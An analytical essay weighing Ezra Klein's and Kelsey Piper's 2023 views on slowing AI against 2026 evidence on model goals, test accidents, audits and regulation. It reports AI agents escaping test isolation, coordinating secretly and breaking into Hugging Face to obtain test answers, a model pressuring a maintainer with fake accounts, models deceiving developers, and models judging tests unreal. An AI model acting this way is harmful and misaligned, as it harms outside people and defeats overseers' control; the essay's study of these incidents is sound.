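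Wiblin suggested that national security agencies might step in once terrorists could use AI. Klein worried that the agencies would want the most powerful AI for themselves, just as many countries had responded to nuclear weapons by wanting more of them. Wiblin replied that the same agencies were used to keeping dangerous biological weapons away from people inside a country, and might do the same for AI.

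### How Klein expected a law to pass

Klein expected Congress to act after something went wrong in a fairly mundane way, such as a death, an outage of critical infrastructure, or a huge scam that cost many people their money. He cited the political science theory of punctuated equilibrium, in which nothing changes for a long time and then a great deal changes at once. He said public attention wasn't enough, since climate change and immigration had plenty of it and Congress was still stuck on both.

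Klein argued that when the time came to legislate, legislators would use whatever ideas were already around, from people they trusted. Experts therefore had to publish detailed proposals, let others criticise them and get to know the legislators and their staff beforehand. Most people have never read *Jump-Starting America*, for example, but Klein understood the book to have been an important part of the CHIPS bill on semiconductors. He said that about seven people end up mattering on any given issue.

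Klein complained that too few of his friends in AI safety had moved to Washington, and that they often couldn't name the legislators working on AI. Many listeners disagreed. In the next episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin said that people worried about AI risk were already doing this work, and that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had brought specific policy ideas to the Senate that week. The think tank where Schumer gave his speech also had a small AI programme, funded mostly or entirely by people worried about existential risk.

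A bigger problem is that laws passed after an accident tend to fit the accident. Klein said that if an AI failure left Houston without electricity for three days, Congress would regulate AI in critical infrastructure, and that would be all. A million deaths would change much more, but a few deaths at a time might change very little, as with American gun laws. The mundane failure he expected would therefore probably not lead to a general interpretability requirement, unless someone had prepared one that also addressed that failure. The accidents of 2026 did bring attention. After a security breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, one Anthropic employee's resignation became "a huge national story", as Yglesias (2026) wrote in *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I.*

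### Impossible standards and late laws

Klein conceded that interpretability might be unattainable. In that case his requirement would amount to an indefinite ban on large models, a longer pause than the open letter asked for, and companies would surely point this out. Congress would then have to defend a position that Klein thought couldn't win, or weaken the rule until the existing models passed. He seems to have expected pressure to weaken it, since he thought legislators feared slowing innovation more than letting it move too fast.

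Klein suggested that Congress might require interpretability "particularly for AI that does X", without saying what X was. Such a law could stop banks from using an unexplained model to decide on loans but still allow the same model to be used for writing emails. That would be much easier to pass, but it would do little to slow the training of the most powerful models. Klein also said many standards were less difficult than interpretability, and mentioned quality and reliability. Someone would have to decide how reliable a model must be and then test for it, and he doubted that anyone could test these models well.

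He also conceded that "policy is a lagging field" and does not stay ahead of exponential progress. He thought governments could build institutions as the dangers grew if AI improved at a moderate pace. If it took off very quickly, he thought there would be almost nothing to do "but hope for the best". This is awkward for his case, which began with the fear that change would accelerate beyond what is safe, because his remedies work best if that fear proves exaggerated.

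In 2023 Klein thought moderate progress was more likely, and he was waiting to see whether the next models would be a big improvement. By December 2025 he was saying, in The Last Invention's *Ezra Klein on the Uncertain Politics of A.I.* (2025), that the idea that AI "will stop here" could no longer be relied on, according to StationLM's transcript.

Faster progress would hurt some of his remedies more than others. Congress would not have to rewrite an interpretability rule for every new model, and courts could apply a standard of reasonable care to dangers nobody had foreseen when the law passed, although only after someone had been harmed. Faster progress would hurt public institutions more. Klein wanted the government to employ about 300 excellent AI experts on high salaries, but in 2025 he said on Conversations with Tyler that federal rules made hiring much too difficult, and that bringing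 in recruits could take a long time because agencies needed exemptions to pay them more.

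## Where they differ, and the evidence on each point

Klein and Piper agreed that competition makes AI companies careless and that slower progress would be better. They differed mainly over how to slow it down, with Piper preferring outside audits and a long pause in development once AI was near human level, and Klein preferring standards for release. Piper feared a catastrophe with no recovery, while Klein talked more about society changing faster than it could cope with.

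Their disagreement depends on facts about the goals of AI systems, the size of the accidents, the strength of audits and rules, and the disadvantages of slowing down while others continue. Nobody had these facts in March 2023, but some have since become available, mostly in 2026. The show notes list goals and accidents among the episode's topics but don't include either speaker's views on them.

### Whether AI systems have coherent goals

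A system with a coherent goal would push towards the same result in many different situations, even when its makers tried to steer it elsewhere, whereas the mistakes of a system without one would not favour any particular result. Researchers have found evidence of both kinds of behaviour.

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested 23 language models on 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They made each model choose between two events at a time, swapping the order to cancel out any habit of picking the first. Then they looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles. The rate was below 1% in the largest models.

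Mazeika and colleagues also gave each event an average value μ and a variance σ², and fitted these numbers to the models' choices with the formula P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. For example, if two events have averages 1 apart and variances of 0.5 each, the formula predicts that the model will pick the one with the higher average about 84% of the time. The formula fitted large models better than small ones, so a single ranking accounted for more of the large models' choices. The researchers concluded that models have value systems "in a meaningful sense", and reported cases of models valuing themselves above people. But the models were answering a questionnaire and didn't have to act on their answers.

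Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied mistakes instead. They ran each task many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into bias squared, the part that repeats from run to run, and variance, the part that changes. Suppose a model is asked to set a thermostat to 20 degrees. If it always chooses 23, its average squared error is 9, all from bias. If it chooses 17 half the time and 23 the other half, the error is still 9, but it all comes from variance because the average setting is right. The researchers' measure, "error-incoherence", is variance as a share of total error, so it would be 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

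Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on tasks including science questions, coding and questions about AI risk. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the more incoherent its errors were. This might have been because harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate but clearly more incoherent. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest was noisy. The researchers expect advanced AI to cause "industrial accidents" more often than it steadily pursues a wrong goal.

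Both results can be true, since a model could rank 500 events consistently and still do badly on a long task. The forecast of industrial accidents has an important exception, which is when training rewards the wrong thing. The researchers thought this had not happened to any meaningful extent on their tasks. Where it does happen, they worry that the resulting bias will dominate as models improve and their other errors shrink.

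A safety test in July 2026 showed how much a model's actions can differ from its answers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) reported that in the most severe case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

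AISI's researchers then replayed the exercise in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, although the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to learn a model's goals by asking about them.

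The same incident shows a limit of the error measure. As a rough illustration, if we treat the 43 runs as repeats of one task and score a clean run 0 and a run with unsanctioned actions 1, the average is 0.21. Bias² is then 0.04 and variance is 0.17, so about 79% of the error counts as incoherent. But creating fake accounts to wear down a maintainer is hardly random. A model that did something harmful and well organised in a fifth of its runs would still be classed as a hot mess, because the measure depends on how often the behaviour occurs and not on how purposeful it is.

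Whether the model had a lasting goal matters little to the maintainer but more for prevention. Hägele and colleagues could reduce variance by averaging many answers, though they note that this rarely works for actions in the world, which often can't be undone. Testers who run enough trials should at least find inconsistent failures, but a model with a stable wrong goal might behave well throughout the tests. A more decisive experiment would measure a model's preferences by questionnaire and then check whether they predict what it does over hundreds of long tasks.

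### Whether accidents will be small enough to learn from

Also in July 2026, OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on experimental agents, meaning AI systems that use tools with little human direction. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from each other. According to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), roughly 700 of them found a way to communicate and work together, and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face concluded that they were trying to get the answers to a test. This looks more like the exception in *The Hot Mess of AI* than its main forecast, since the behavior wasn't random: hundreds of agents cooperated for more than two days to get test answers.

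The accident was easily small enough to recover from. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets and no other customer-facing models or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). To count as a warning shot, the accident must also change policy, and it is less clear whether it has.

OpenAI acted first, pausing frontier training efforts on 18 August and moving resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the decision to the break-in and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's own risk framework.

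California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The liability rule Klein wanted in 2023 also centres on foreseeability. OpenAI replied that it was working on the problem and that the case targets something "every major AI lab" faces (The Straits Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). If courts accepted that as a defence, liability would do little about the race, because companies could excuse carelessness by pointing to equally careless rivals.

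Bonta relied on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance. He is seeking $2,500 per proven violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as a violation, the total penalty would be $400,000. If it counted each of the 700 agents, the total would be $3.5 million. Neither sum would delay a product launch at a company of OpenAI's size. The court orders he wants, or the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, could matter much more.

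*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Euronews report that the European Union's AI Office had begun looking into OpenAI and Anthropic. Formal investigations could open in December and could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

In Klein's model, a mundane accident leads Congress to act. The failure and the attention it drew match that model, but the response matches it less well, because it came from the company itself, a state official and European regulators, and the officials used existing laws. Klein had underrated how much they could do without Congress. He was closer to right in warning that the response would be tailored to the accident. OpenAI promised more isolated test environments, tighter internet restrictions and more monitoring, and AISI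 made similar changes to its own testing. These measures help against this kind of escape but help less against a dangerous model that a company has already released.

Learning also depends on hearing about the accidents. California alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Tests at other organizations failed for different reasons. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that OpenAI's agents had found a way out, while Anthropic and Meta had connected models to the internet by mistake and AISI had done so on purpose. In every case, he said, nobody was monitoring the tests.

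The accidents continued after July. In October, during a test by an outside company, agents probed the research group Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff, but didn't reach any private data, as described in Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*. Compulsory reporting would show whether such incidents are becoming rarer relative to the amount of testing, but not how bad the worst one will be, because a large accident could still follow a long series of small ones. Piper's case for stopping early depends on that possibility.

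### Whether audits and rules can keep pace

Outside scrutiny in 2026 helped uncover problems that companies had missed. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' hacking tests and disclosed three break-ins at real organisations. In August, it found a fourth while gathering transcripts to share with METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) dates that break-in to January, so it had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic found it before METR had examined the transcripts, which is an argument for audits that doesn't depend on the auditor's skill.

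METR also investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Ajeya Cotra, who ran *Planned Obsolescence* with Piper in 2023, is one of three people credited in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The three spent six days on site at OpenAI and found that the agents had coordinated through a shared message board that nobody had authorised. Piper had wanted audits to prevent accidents, but this inquiry came after one.

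AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it, using simulated hacking exercises with the model's protective filters off. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, and created fake identities to deceive developers. Klein had worried about "audit-washing", but in this case the testers found the dangerous behaviour and OpenAI still released the model. That may have been reasonable, since the released version had filters meant to block such attacks. But an audit can slow a lab down only if a bad result has some consequence.

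Klein's doubts about the auditors' understanding have also gained some support. One outside partner had built all the tests in which Anthropic's four break-ins occurred, and a misconfiguration had connected the supposedly offline models to the internet. AISI lost control of its own exercise, and the October incidents at Epoch AI also arose from an outside evaluation. Results are also hard to interpret when a model has concluded that its surroundings aren't real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even then, partly because the models' stated reasons for that conclusion were often invalid.

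The amount of material is another problem. After finding the fourth break-in, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. A person reading one transcript a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read the flagged ones. Auditors will therefore have to rely on AI to check AI, and they will need an independent way to learn what the checking model misses.

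Klein's standards applied only at release, so they would have missed most of this. The models in these incidents were undergoing tests, and OpenAI's were experimental. Piper's idea of audits before training addresses the right stage, and OpenAI has moved towards part of it. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The documentation would ideally be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk used in other safety-critical industries, but OpenAI treats that as an aspiration. Piper's version was stricter in one respect, because outsiders would do the testing.

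The law has been slow. Five months after the break-in, European officials were still assessing the companies' replies, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers this kind of testing. That fits Klein's remark that policy is "a lagging field". By the end of 2025, neither he nor Piper was counting on AI progress to stall. A good test of both audits and rules would be whether a company that fails an outside check delays its model and fixes the problem before continuing.

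### Whether anyone can slow down while rivals continue

People were raising the objection about China before the episode came out. *GPT-4* (Welch and Schneider, 2023), a discussion in the newsletter ChinaTalk, appeared on 17 March, four days earlier. Jordan Schneider said it would be nice if everyone slowed down and absorbed a tenth of the economic changes from AI before bringing on the rest, but hundreds of billions of dollars were at stake, along with the geopolitics. Nathan Labenz, who had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, wanted more time before GPT-5, some of it for interpretability research that might detect deception. As with Klein's and Piper's proposals, it is easier to agree that more time would help than to say who should give up their lead to get it.

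OpenAI's pause in August shows that a leading lab can stop some of its work while its rivals carry on. In 2023 Klein doubted that Sam Altman would keep his job for long if he announced that AI had gone too far. Altman has not quite said that, but he has since put his name to a proposal for limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the company's post, developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each of a series of thresholds before continuing. The limits would change as people became more confident in safety and as human capabilities grew.

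This resembles Piper's step-by-step schedule from 2023. Each lab would face the check when it reached the threshold, which avoids the unevenness of a pause on fixed dates. OpenAI argues that a lab holding back alone can lose ground, and that common rules would let each lab know what its competitors have to do. It said its own pause set it back competitively, so it has an obvious interest in rules that would hold its competitors back too, though this doesn't make the rules a bad idea.

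In the proposal, OpenAI wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, but it hasn't settled the hardest parts, which are the threshold and how a lab would pass. It suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to help judge when a model reaches a threshold. Labs can estimate perplexity in advance, as OpenAI did with GPT-4's prediction error, but it is a poor guide to specific skills. Two models with equal perplexity might differ greatly in their ability to break into a website.

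An agreement among American labs would still not bind Chinese ones. A slowdown shorter than the American lead would keep the United States ahead but leave less time for another slowdown. A longer one would give up the lead unless China also slowed down. Piper's final pause would last as long as alignment takes, which could easily be longer than the lead, while Klein's standards might delay labs by only months. Her plan therefore depends far more than his on an agreement with China. The strongest evidence for her plan would be a check that inspectors could carry out in both countries, and a lab in each that had stopped because of it.
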